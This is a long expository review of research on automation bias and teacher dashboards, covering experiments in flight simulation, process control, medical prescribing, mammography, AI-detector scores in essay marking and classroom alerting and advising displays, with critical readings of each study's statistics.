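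Participants who had not been told the rate were more willing to report a mine when the aid was set to report mines more readily, and their bias score fell from 1.12 to 1.01. They had no obvious reason to change, because the number of mines was the same at both settings. The informed group's scores, 1.12 and 1.09, did not differ significantly.

However, the information did not make people better at finding mines. Both groups were less sensitive with the looser aid than in their second block without an aid. Informed participants trusted the aid more overall, but neither group trusted it less at the looser setting. This makes sense because 79% of the rectangles still contained a mine, compared with 87% at the stricter setting.

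The explanation was also slightly wrong. The researchers told participants to expect false alarms in 24% or 12% of trials, but these were percentages of the images without a mine, so the true figures were 12% and 6% of all trials. They also mentioned that the setting would affect how many mines the aid detected. The steadier bias may therefore have come from knowing the aid had been adjusted rather than from knowing the exact rate. Knocton and colleagues suggest that future studies tell people how likely an alert is to be true, which is closer to what they need to know when one appears.

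### Notifications for teachers

Alerts do not always get people to look. Sun, Daltry and colleagues (2025) tested notifications that prompted pre-primary teachers to view a dashboard about the children's use of learning software. Their brief for the research organisation EdTech Hub, *Designing Digital Notifications to Support Teacher Uptake of Data Dashboards*, reports that in a comparison of three versions, the notifications had no effect on how much the children used their devices and a negligible effect on what they learned. They conclude that the notifications did not change teaching in a way that affected learning.

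In the ASSISTments experiment, by contrast, a pop-up message led more teachers to open their first report. The results may not conflict, because children's device use does not show whether their teachers opened the dashboard. Some teachers may have ignored the notifications, and others may have looked at the data without changing what they did. A prompt to view a dashboard also gives much less information than an exclamation mark beside a particular child's name, because the teacher still has to find out whether anything is wrong.

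## How advice changes what people conclude

When a display gives advice as well as an alert, the job of the person monitoring the system changes from finding the cause of a problem to deciding whether to accept the cause the display suggests. Someone who accepts every suggestion makes exactly the same mistakes as the software.

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" for letting an automated cue replace one's own search for evidence. It can cause omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the aid did not point it out, and commission errors, in which they follow the aid's advice when it is wrong. Omission errors are hard to prove because people also miss problems when they have no aid, so a miss may not be due to the aid.

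### Errors with an aid that is nearly always right

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without an aid. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered a red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. These events happened 100 times over eight trials.

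Half of the students also had an aid that announced these events and showed which button to press. It did not announce six of the events and gave a wrong instruction at six others. The researchers had told the students that the aid could fail in both ways, but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

| Correct responses | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events where the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
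| 6 events where it stayed silent | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events where its instruction was wrong | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six silent events, while those without it missed 0.2, so the aid caused most of the misses. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, even though the gauge or map that contradicted each instruction was on the same screen. Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

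Dixon's participants, by contrast, caught nearly all the failures that their miss-prone aid did not report, but the aid missed so many that they could not rely on it to monitor for them. The tasks differed in other ways too, but people probably keep watching when an aid often fails and stop when it rarely does, so they miss the rare failures.

On average, the students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who thought it was wrong more often tended to make fewer errors, but this may be because students who checked its instructions discovered more of its mistakes.

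Over the whole task, the aid added about 11 correct responses and took away about 6, as the bottom row of the table shows. The 1999 paper's abstract says that students without an aid outperformed those with one, which is true of the 12 events where the aid failed but not of the task as a whole.

### Three routes to a commission error

Skitka's experiment shows that people followed wrong instructions, but it doesn't show whether they had looked at the gauges first. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, recorded what people looked at. Their participants supervised a simulated life-support system that automatically kept the air in a space capsule within safe limits until a valve leaked or stuck or a sensor failed. A warning light then came on, and participants had to work out which of nine faults had occurred and order the right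 repair, while also noting the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicking on an icon whenever it appeared.

The operator has to click on a tank, flow meter or graph to see the readings that reveal the fault, and each click shows the values for ten seconds. The researchers could therefore compare the readings each participant opened with those needed to confirm a diagnosis.

In the first experiment, 56 engineering students trained for a day and passed a test on the faults. Fourteen diagnosed every fault themselves, and 42 had an aid that named the fault. (Some versions of the aid also recommended or carried out the repair, but this did not significantly affect commission errors.) The researchers warned the students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid was right about 18 faults in a row and then wrong about one.

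Eighteen of the 42 students followed the wrong diagnosis, whereas 13 of the 14 without an aid identified the same fault correctly. Seven of the 18 had skipped at least one necessary reading. The other 11 had opened all the readings they needed to recognize that the diagnosis was wrong, but still ordered the wrong repair.

Students who caught the mistake spent longer on each reading than they had with earlier faults, which suggests they noticed that something did not fit. Students who followed the wrong diagnosis spent no longer than usual. They might have noticed the contradiction and dismissed it, or not taken it in.

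To find out which, Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment with 88 students. As soon as a student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked which readings the student had opened and what those readings had shown. This resembles the freeze in SAGAT, except that the questions were about a decision the student had just made. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis. Six had not checked all the necessary readings, and four had opened them all but could not report them correctly. Only one knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and that student could not give a clear reason.

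People can make a commission error because they check incompletely, look at the information without taking it in, or discount contrary evidence. Discounting was the rarest of the three, though it is perhaps what most people imagine when they hear "bias". Preventing these errors requires knowing which cause is at work, since a reminder to check does little for people who have already looked at everything.

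The evidence that people look at information without taking it in is the weakest, because it rests on four people's answers. Three of them said that the nitrogen flow had been normal when it was far too low. The aid's wrong diagnosis had led them to expect a normal flow, and that expectation may have made them misread the value or misremember it later. Manzey and colleagues think these people looked at the value without attending to it. Poor memory alone is an unlikely explanation, because only 4 of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis had similar trouble recalling what they had checked.

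How thoroughly students checked a diagnosis depended partly on how much effort it took. In the first experiment, they did 98% of the necessary checks when two readings were enough to confirm a diagnosis, but 91% when they also had to intervene in the system to tell two similar faults apart.

### Seeing the aid fail

In the second experiment, half of the students saw the aid make a mistake at the start. Only 2 of these 44 followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen it fail. The early failure also lowered the first group's trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Their checking did not decline as their trust returned. They opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% in the other group.

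A long run of correct diagnoses did not clearly make people more careless. Among the students who had never seen a failure, 6 of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and 3 of 22 did so after 20 correct ones. The numbers are too small to show that longer experience helped, and two hours in a laboratory are weak evidence of how people would behave after years in a control room.

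Manzey and colleagues report on two earlier studies from the same research group that used the same kind of task. A wrong diagnosis was followed by 21% of participants in one study and 75% in the other, so there is no typical rate. In both studies, participants who followed the wrong diagnosis had generally checked less than the others. In the study with the 21% rate, participants who had experienced a failure during training were less inclined to accept diagnoses without checking them.

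The kind of failure people have seen also matters. The 75% rate comes from *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), in which 24 people trained on the simulation. Some saw the aid miss faults during training, and the others only heard that it might fail. Those who had seen misses watched more carefully for faults the aid had not reported and made fewer omission errors. But they checked its diagnoses no more carefully than the others and made just as many commission errors. People may therefore learn to guard only against the kind of failure they have experienced.

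Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded from earlier research that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The later experiment fits this conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate", but a drop from 9 errors to 2 is still worthwhile.

### Wrong advice in medicine

Similar errors appear when people prescribe drugs. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 students near the end of their medical degrees to prescribe for nine invented patients. Each patient's list of requested medicines included one that was clearly unsafe for that patient. In a third of cases, the software gave no alerts. In another third, it correctly warned against the unsafe medicine. In the rest, it gave no alert for the unsafe medicine and warned against a safe one. The researchers told students that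 alerts were occasionally wrong and to always check them in the built-in drug reference.

| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students missed the unsafe medicine | 49% | 8% | 78% |
| Students left out a safe medicine | 7% | 5% | 64% |

With both types of error weighted equally, students made 0.57 errors per patient without alerts, 0.14 with correct alerts and 1.42 with wrong ones. The software would reduce errors overall if it were right for more than about two-thirds of patients and students followed it as readily as they did in the study.

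The experiment cannot cleanly separate the effects of the two kinds of error, because the software always made both with the same patient. A student who had just removed a safe medicine may have thought the problem was solved and stopped looking for another. Some of the extra misses may therefore come from the false alert rather than the missing one.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

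When the suggested rating was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated 20% correctly, the moderately experienced 25% and the most experienced 46%. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggested rating that was too high.

These drops show how much the suggestions affected the ratings, but not how much harm the wrong suggestions did. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *New Study AI Bias and Mammography Assessment*, the researchers did not test the radiologists without the AI system, so nobody knows how many of the 12 mammograms they would have rated correctly alone. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, adds that systems in clinical use are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40 and that the ratings had no consequences.

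Two newer studies that compared people with and without AI suggest that experience helps protect them from wrong findings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked at brain scans, and on some the AI had marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm (a bulge in an artery). Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings by themselves but in only 7 of 30 with the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), wrong feedback on X-rays lowered accuracy by 9.6% among students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers.

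It may protect them less from omission errors. Sánchez describes a study in which ten readers from Britain's national breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers also looked at these cancers less often and for less time, which suggests that they checked the images incompletely. The size of the drop is uncertain because the study had only ten readers and its test set contained unusually many AI errors.

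### Advice from language models

Someone reading an X-ray can check a mark on it fairly easily by looking at the marked spot. A language model can instead give a whole diagnosis in fluent prose, and Sánchez argues that checking it takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis oneself.

In one randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's suggestions. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three cases. These physicians reasoned less accurately than the others, even though all 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it cannot show whether the course helped. The comparison group had the model's unaltered suggestions, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice.

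Advice can also change a decision without changing the interpretation behind it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), trainee radiologists read breast images alongside a language model's estimate of risk. Wrong estimates did not significantly affect how accurately the trainees chose the BI-RADS category, but they significantly worsened decisions about the patient's management. In 19% of the cases where trainees had chosen the right category, they changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate. They chose the wrong category but the right management in only 4% of evaluations.

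This looks like discounting, which only one of Manzey's students did. Trainees may have trusted their own judgement about the image but not about the consequences for the patient. If an estimate was too high, some may also have ordered a further test to be safe. Either way, a study that scored only the interpretation would have found little wrong.

People can also underuse a language model. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed difficult written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4, now an old model. Those with access scored 76% and the others 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the physicians gained so little. They may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

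### A score that is not a recommendation

Software can affect a judgement it gives no advice about. In *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing*, Du, Liu and Xian (2026) asked 214 university teachers to mark the same undergraduate essay on online education. Each teacher also received a report from an invented AI detector, which gave the essay's "AI content" as either 7% or 87%. Half of the teachers in each group saw four rather formulaic sentences in the essay marked in red.

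| AI content and highlighting | Mark (out of 100) | Language (out of 7) | Logical structure (out of 7) | Inclination to intervene (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7%, none | 73.3 | 5.73 | 4.49 | 3.40 |
| 7%, red | 71.9 | 5.19 | 4.37 | 3.72 |
| 87%, none | 60.6 | 4.05 | 3.53 | 4.89 |
| 87%, red | 51.6 | 2.89 | 2.89 | 5.66 |

Without highlighting, teachers gave the essay almost 13 fewer marks when the score was 87% than when it was 7%. Highlighting lowered the mark by another 9 when the score was 87% but made no significant difference when it was 7%. Teachers who saw the high score were also more inclined to demand revisions or ask the student to explain how the essay came about.

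None of this is a commission error in the usual sense, because the report gave teachers no advice on marking to follow. It recommended no mark and made no claim about the quality of the essay. Du and colleagues explain the effect as anchoring, in which a number that people see first influences their later judgements. In its strict form, anchoring pulls an estimate towards the number, so teachers who saw 87 should have given higher marks than those who saw 7, but they gave lower ones. The number probably made teachers suspicious, and the red sentences then gave them something specific to suspect.

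Some of the drop may also be deliberate. A teacher who believes that software wrote an essay has a reason to rate it low for originality, and one of the language questions asked whether the writing seemed natural. Ratings for logical structure also fell, by about one point out of seven when nothing was highlighted. This is better evidence that the score distorted how teachers read the essay, because an argument is equally coherent whoever wrote it. But the separate ratings agreed so closely that teachers may have been expressing one overall impression.

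The experiment used a single essay in Chinese, two extreme scores and a fictitious detector. The highlighting came with wording that called for a manual review, so its effect may not be due to the colour. Every teacher saw a report, so the gap could arise partly because a score of 7% reassured teachers and raised their marks. In practice, teachers would usually know something about the student, and Du and colleagues expect the effect to be smaller.

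### Whether following a good aid is a mistake

An aid that is right 94% of the time is more accurate than many people, and checking it takes time they could spend on other work. Following the aid will sometimes lead to an error, as will any other policy. Skitka's figures support this argument, because students with the aid did better overall despite their omission and commission errors. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that the word "over-reliance" can misrepresent the causes of these errors and so lead to remedies, such as more training, that do not address all of them.

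If an aid is wrong 6% of the time and a check always reveals the mistake, 100 checks prevent six errors. Checking everything is therefore worthwhile only if an error is worse than the effort of about 17 checks. A pilot should check advice about an engine fire, but someone sorting holiday photographs can accept the software's labels.

This argument can justify incomplete checking in some circumstances, but it is a much weaker justification for the other two routes. Discounting contrary evidence makes sense only if the evidence is less trustworthy than the aid. Skitka's students knew that their gauges were always right, so a student who had read the gauge had no good reason to obey an instruction that contradicted it. People who look without taking anything in spend time on a check but learn nothing from it, so weighing effort against benefit can't justify what they do.

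The mammography results are harder to judge. If the percentages apply to the 40 test images, the least experienced radiologists rated about 62% of the images correctly (80% of the 28 with a correct AI suggestion and 20% of the 12 with a wrong one). Copying every suggestion would have given them 70%. They followed most of the wrong suggestions but also gave a wrong rating for a fifth of the images where the suggestion was right, so telling them to rely less on the AI could have lowered their accuracy.

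They had difficulty telling good suggestions from bad ones, a problem of sensitivity rather than response bias. A warning about automation bias may change only how readily people accept advice, making them reject more advice, both good and bad.

People can sometimes adjust to bad advice without being able to say what is wrong with it. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, had 260 people review an algorithm's scores for job applicants. Some of them were given an algorithm that discriminated against certain applicants, and about 60% of this group did not report noticing the discrimination when asked. The group as a whole still changed more of the scores than people given a fair algorithm did.

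Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach also describe earlier experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc that found no general tendency to follow algorithms. Participants relied more on negative advice when it concerned a member of an ethnic minority with a poor reputation. In such cases people may accept advice because they already believe what it implies, and use it as an excuse to act on that belief.

### When reliance counts as bias

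Relying on advice is a bias only if people could reasonably have done better with what they had. To show this, a study needs results for the same cases without advice, as in the experiments by Skitka, Manzey and Lyell. Participants also need evidence that the advice is wrong, and they must be able to get it, understand it and trust it more than the aid. The teachers in the essay experiment had no such evidence about who had written the essay, so their suspicion was not clearly unreasonable, though its effect on the rest of their marking was.

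The consequences of an error also matter. Manzey's first experiment meets the other conditions better than most, since the readings clearly contradicted the diagnosis and nearly everyone without an aid identified the fault correctly. But a student who ordered the wrong repair could try another one, and had to keep the system stable by hand in the meantime. Some students may have thought it reasonable to try the aid's diagnosis first, although they were instructed to check it before ordering a repair.

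A changed answer does not by itself show that someone deferred to the advice, because the advice may have led them to real evidence. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists who changed a rating after seeing AI output said about equally often that they had overlooked a finding the AI highlighted and that they trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. Researchers therefore need to record what people look at or ask them why they changed their minds. They also need to include both correct and incorrect advice in realistic proportions to work out the net effect.

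To show that the bias is a response to automation, researchers need to compare automated advice with advice from people. Sánchez describes an experiment that gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy similarly in both cases, so at least some of what researchers call automation bias may be a general weakness in how people take advice.

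## Showing, alerting and advising compared among teachers

Researchers have rarely tested mirroring, alerting and advising displays against each other. *Orchestration tools to support the teacher during student collaboration* (van Leeuwen and Rummel, 2019) reviewed software for teachers whose students work in groups. Most of the studies it covered were small and exploratory, most tested tools that only mirrored data, and the results for teachers were mixed. The fractions experiment by van Leeuwen and colleagues is one of the few to compare all three kinds of display. Later studies have added time pressure or moved the comparison into real classrooms.

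### The fractions experiment

The 53 participants were nearly all women in their early twenties who were training to teach in Dutch primary schools or had just qualified. They had about two years' teaching experience on average. The researchers sorted them by experience, then randomly assigned 18 to the mirroring dashboard, 17 to the alerting one and 18 to the advising one.

All the teachers judged the same eight invented classes of five pairs, in random order, and could study each class for up to seven minutes. In six classes, the researchers altered one pair's indicators to suggest a problem and kept the other four pairs near the average. Besides the pair stuck on common denominators and the pair stuck in an argument, one pair was off task, one was guessing, one took turns instead of working together, and one had a child who dominated. The other two classes had no problem and showed no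 alert or advice.

After each class, teachers named the pair in trouble or answered "none". If they named a pair, they also classified its problem as cognitive, social or both, and explained why.

| | Mirroring | Alerting | Advising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes judged correctly (out of 8) | 6.50 | 6.82 | 7.11 |
| Time per class | 59 s | 60 s | 69 s |
| Effort of choosing a pair (1–9) | 3.65 | 3.65 | 3.07 |
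| Confidence in the choice (1–10) | 7.12 | 7.15 | 7.55 |
| Stance of the explanation (1–4) | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Indicators cited in the explanation | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |

Only the last two rows contain significant differences, both between mirroring and advising. Van Leeuwen and colleagues concluded that the type of dashboard affected how teachers interpreted a problem but not whether they detected it.

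### Whether detection stayed the same

The conclusion about detection is too strong for the data. Teachers with the mirroring dashboard already judged 81% of the classes correctly. They averaged only 1.5 errors, so alerts or advice had few to prevent. Teachers with the advising dashboard averaged 0.9 errors, about 40% fewer.

If the true difference between mirroring and advising is as large as the one observed, an experiment with 18 people in each group has only about a 40% chance of finding a significant difference. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.1 to 1.3 classes, so advice may have had no effect on detection or may have prevented most of the errors.

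The printed statistics are also inconsistent. Van Leeuwen and colleagues report F(2,50) = 1.68 and p = .12 for detection. F compares the variation between the three groups with the variation within them, and p is the chance of an F at least this large if the displays made no difference. An F of 1.68 gives a p of about .20, not .12. Neither p-value is significant, but .12 makes the result look closer to significance than it was.

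Detection was probably easier than it would be in a real class, where several pairs will look unusual at once, some of them for harmless reasons. In the study, four of the five pairs were average by design, so a teacher could open an overview that showed one indicator for all five and look for the odd one out. The mirroring group opened an average of 5.7 of the 6 overviews per class, compared with 4.2 in the alerting group and 4.6 in the advising group.

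The teachers were also under little time pressure. The researchers asked them to be quick, as if a class were waiting, but there were no consequences for being slow. Teachers spent 80 to 100 seconds on the first class and 40 to 60 seconds on the last.

Every alert in the experiment was correct. A teacher who always chose the marked pair, and answered "none" when no pair was marked, would have scored 8 out of 8. The alerted and advised teachers scored about one point less, so they must have sometimes not followed a correct alert or reported a problem in a class with no alert. In the class with the dominating child, for example, the published percentages imply that 3 of the 18 advised teachers did not choose the marked pair.

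Those percentages also imply that teachers erred more often when a class had no problem, which the average scores don't show. Across all three dashboards, they wrongly named a pair as being in trouble in about 30 of their 106 judgements of problem-free classes. They made about the same number of errors in 318 judgements of classes with a problem. They had been told to find out whether a pair was in trouble, and most classes contained such a pair, so they may have leaned towards reporting a problem.

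Teachers with alerts or advice still looked at other pairs, opening the pages of 3.8 of the five pairs on average, compared with 3.0 in the mirroring group, though this difference was not significant. They may have been checking the alert against the other pairs, which would explain why alerts saved no time. Looking at other pairs might also help teachers notice problems that an alert misses, but the experiment did not include any.

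### Whether advised teachers understood more

The researchers scored the explanations using codes adapted from van Es and Sherin's codes for noticing. For stance, a description of what the pair did scored 1, a judgement without reasons scored 2, a judgement with reasons scored 3, and a judgement with reasons that also ruled out an alternative scored 4. The score for evidence was the number of dashboard indicators the teacher mentioned.

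Advised teachers gave reasons more often but cited fewer data. Van Leeuwen and colleagues suggest that the mirroring group concentrated on what the screen showed, while the advised group concentrated on what it meant. They regard this as initial evidence in favour of advising dashboards.

Teachers could have earned much the same scores by copying the advice. One piece of advice stated that the pair, John and Emma, seemed to have a cognitive problem. It said they needed more and more attempts and did not seem proficient at simplifying fractions, so they got stuck on adding and subtracting. A teacher who copied this text would score 3 for stance, because it gives a judgement with reasons, and 2 for evidence, because it refers to two indicators. The advised teachers averaged 2.7 for stance and 1.8 for evidence.

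The alerting group, which had no text to copy, scored 2.5 for stance. Copying may not explain the whole gain, because an alert might leave teachers more time to think about one pair. But this evidence is weak, since the alerting group did not differ significantly from either of the other groups.

The scores also cover only 160 comments, from four of the eight classes. One of these classes had no problem, so any comment on it explained trouble that did not exist, yet could still get a high score. The size of the effect on stance is also uncertain, because the paper gives it as almost two standard deviations but the printed F value implies about 1.1, which is still large.

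The problem type teachers chose is a better test of whether they copied the advice. The table shows how many of the teachers who picked the right pair also chose the type the designers had intended. The right-hand column combines the mirroring and alerting groups, and is calculated from the published percentages for the advised group and for all teachers.

| Problem | Intended type | With advice | Without advice |
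|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck on fractions | Cognitive | 78% | about 61% |
| Off task | Cognitive | 17% | about 55% |
| One child dominating | Social | 87% | about 90% |
| Taking turns | Social | 100% | about 96% |
| Stuck in an argument | Both | 76% | about 35% |
| Guessing | Both | 78% | about 54% |

Teachers with advice were twice as likely to choose the intended type for the quarrelling pair. The indicators cannot show that a pair is arguing, so the advice text gave teachers information they could hardly have worked out from the data. For the two social problems, teachers chose the intended type without help.

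For the off-task pair, surprisingly only 3 of the 18 advised teachers accepted the type in the advice, while about half of those who received no advice chose it. This class was one of the four with coded comments, so at least some of the advised group's explanations were not copies.

The label "cognitive" may explain the reversal. The answer form defined a cognitive problem as one related to the content of the task or to understanding it, which doesn't fit two children chatting very well. A teacher could agree that the pair was off task and still call the problem social. The reversal may also be partly chance, because the groups are small and nobody planned the class-by-class comparisons. It helps explain why the averages for problem type (70%, 73% and 77% in the three groups) did not differ significantly, because advice that changes answers in opposite directions in different classes has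 little effect on an average.

The teachers' comments show that the talk indicator caused much of the disagreement. When a pair talked a lot and the advice gave a cognitive cause, some teachers thought the children were chatting, had fallen out or had lost their motivation. When the advice described a pair as arguing, some thought the children might be having a good discussion about the mathematics. One teacher pointed out that the dashboard could not show which interpretation was right.

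Van Leeuwen and colleagues conclude that teachers did not simply accept the advice, and the evidence supports this. But the designers of the experiment decided what was wrong with each pair and wrote the advice to match, so every disagreement counted against the teacher. The pairs were fictional, so there were no real children who could have proved a dissenting teacher right. The study therefore shows that teachers sometimes reject good advice, but not whether they would reject bad advice or whether confidently worded advice about the wrong cause would raise their stance scores just as much.

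Teachers did not seem to know when their interpretation was doubtful. They agreed with the designers much less often about the type of problem than about which pair had the problem, yet they were almost equally confident in both answers, at just over 7 out of 10.

### Adding time pressure

Van Leeuwen and Rummel (2020), in *Comparing teachers' use of mirroring and advising dashboards*, showed teachers similar invented classes and found a clearer benefit from advising. Teachers with the advising dashboard detected the problem pair more often, with less effort and more confidence. They generally opened the marked pair first, then looked at as much as they could about the other pairs. Teachers with the mirroring dashboard generally started with the class overviews and sometimes ran out of time before checking individual pairs.

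In another study, the same two researchers interviewed ten primary teachers and then ran an experiment. Its design is so similar to that of the 2020 experiment that the two may share participants, in which case their results would not be independent.

In the interviews, the teachers reacted to drawings of a teacher using each kind of dashboard. Most were comfortable with the mirroring dashboards. They were more divided about the other kinds and disliked scenes in which the teacher followed the software without thinking. Some wanted to know what the software's advice was based on, and several thought they knew things about their students that no dashboard could capture. They became more willing to hand over work when many groups wanted help at once. Most would then accept even an intervening dashboard for a while, for instance so that they could finish explaining something to one group.

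Van Leeuwen and Rummel interpret this as a conflict between two kinds of control that teachers want, keeping the lesson running smoothly and making the decisions themselves. Advice threatens their control over decisions, and when the class is calm, it does little to help the lesson run smoothly. When the class is busy, teachers may be glad to give up some control over decisions to keep order.

In a test of this, 35 trainee and newly qualified teachers had 50 seconds to judge each class. Seventeen used a mirroring dashboard and 18 used an advising one. The task was otherwise much the same as in 2019, so the results can be compared with the 2019 results.

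| | Mirroring | Advising |
|---|---|---|
| Correct out of 8, up to seven minutes | 6.50 | 7.11 |
| Correct out of 8, 50 seconds | 6.65 | 7.50 |
| Effort (1–9), up to seven minutes | 3.65 | 3.07 |
| Effort (1–9), 50 seconds | 4.52 | 2.77 |
| Confidence (1–10), up to seven minutes | 7.12 | 7.55 |
| Confidence (1–10), 50 seconds | 6.74 | 7.94 |

All three differences between the dashboards were significant under the time limit. Van Leeuwen and Rummel conclude that time pressure probably determines whether an advising dashboard improves detection.

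The comparison gives little support for the idea that time pressure made advice more valuable by making the raw data harder to use. If it had, teachers with the mirroring dashboard should have done worse with less time, but they did slightly better. The advantage of advice grew from 0.61 to 0.85 classes, but chance could easily produce an increase of 0.24 with such small groups. One result was significant and the other was not, but that does not show that the two effects differ.

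The results of both experiments are easier to explain if advice helps detection somewhat with or without a time limit, and the first experiment was too small to establish this. Their average suggests a gain of about three-quarters of a class out of eight. The 50-second limit was also mild, because teachers in the first experiment had needed only about a minute.

Time pressure seems to have had more effect on effort. Under the time limit, the task became harder for teachers with the mirroring dashboard and, if anything, easier for those with advice, so the gap between the two groups tripled. Teachers without advice apparently kept up their accuracy by working harder. They managed this for eight short trials but might not be able to sustain it for a whole school day.

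The score of 7.50 is close to the 8 that a teacher would get by following every mark. Hurried teachers may have followed the advice more readily, which could only help them because the advice was always right. If the detector made mistakes, following it as readily would lead to commission errors. The rise in confidence would then also be dangerous, since a confident teacher is less likely to check.

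### Notifications at interactive tables

Better detection is useful only if students benefit from it. *MTFeedback* (Martinez-Maldonado, Clayphan and colleagues, 2015) tested alerts in university classes where small groups worked at interactive tabletops. The software compared what each group had made with an expert's version and a list of common misconceptions. It then sent notifications to a dashboard that the teacher carried. Ninety-five students and three teachers took part in two sets of six sessions.

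In a study comparing a mirroring dashboard with an alerting one, teachers' feedback significantly influenced students' achievement only with alerts, according to van Leeuwen and colleagues. The researchers who ran the study report that the alerts helped teachers direct their attention and give relevant feedback.

That is the most direct link between alerts and learning in this group of studies, but it is fragile. With only three teachers, the result can depend on one teacher's style. Again, a significant effect in one condition but not in the other does not show that the conditions differ.

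The standard used to trigger alerts may matter as much as the alerts themselves. A notification that a group's work matches a known misconception partly serves as advice because, unlike the exclamation mark in the fractions class, it gives the teacher a good idea of what the group has misunderstood.

### Three conditions in Estonian classrooms

*Studying teacher withitness in the wild* (Kasepalu, Chejara and colleagues, 2023) compared displays during ordinary lessons. "Withitness" is an old term for a teacher's ability to know what is happening in class and act on it. The 24 teachers came from six schools and averaged almost 16 years' experience. Their students sat in groups of four, discussed a topic face to face and wrote a joint text on their own computers, whose microphones recorded the talk. Each teacher followed three to eight groups.

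All 24 teachers taught without a dashboard, and 19 also taught with a mirroring dashboard, which showed a network of who spoke after whom, a word cloud of what each group had said and a count of the changes to each group's text. Twelve taught with a version that added alerts and advice to the mirroring display.

In the third version, software predicted how well each group was doing on three aspects of collaboration, such as how committed each student was to the task. When a prediction was low, a researcher handed the teacher a sheet of paper that named the weak aspect and suggested what to do. For example, the researchers' remedies for a student who was doing nothing included talking to that student and finding out what was wrong.

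| | No dashboard | Mirroring | Alerts and advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 24 | 19 | 12 |
| Workload (0–100) | 35.6 | 30.4 | 24.4 |
| Teachers who intervened | 46% | 74% | 33% |
| Teachers who helped a group manage its collaboration | 4% | 26% | 25% |

#### Awareness

Teachers' sensitivity (d′) rose from −0.05 without a dashboard, which is no better than guessing, to 1.9 with the mirroring dashboard. An unbiased person with a d′ of 1.9 would be right about 83% of the time. Sensitivity was highest with the mirroring dashboard, so adding alerts and advice did not raise it further.

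The measure behind these values is limited, with only three true-or-false statements about the lesson. Kasepalu and colleagues adapted it from SAGAT but let the lesson continue while teachers answered. Teachers in a pilot took between 5 and 21 minutes to answer twelve statements, so the researchers cut the list to four. They later dropped one more because they had no way to check whether students had learned from the task. The remaining statements were that all students had expressed their ideas, that all were actively discussing, and that all groups would finish in time.

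Three true-or-false answers cannot give a stable measure of one teacher's sensitivity (d′). If two of the statements are true and one is false, the hit rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100% and the false-alarm rate only 0% or 100%, so d′ depends heavily on how the analysis handles rates of 0% and 100%. The paper's values for response bias (c), −18.8 in one condition and −8.5 in another, also seem wrong, because they would require hit and false-alarm rates far closer to 100% than any questionnaire could measure.

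How the researchers shortened the list of statements may have favoured the dashboard. They removed statements on which the pilot teachers' answers varied very little or did not change between teaching without data and teaching with the mirroring dashboard. This is a sensible way to find informative questions, but it tends to keep those on which a dashboard makes a difference.

Two of the remaining statements also suited this display particularly well. The statement "all students expressed their ideas" is false if even one student in any group stays silent, and a teacher following eight groups by ear can easily miss that student. The network showed who had spoken, so like the pie charts in the 2014 experiment by van Leeuwen and colleagues, it gave a direct view of something tedious to observe. The gain in awareness is therefore believable, but it may mostly be awareness of who takes part.

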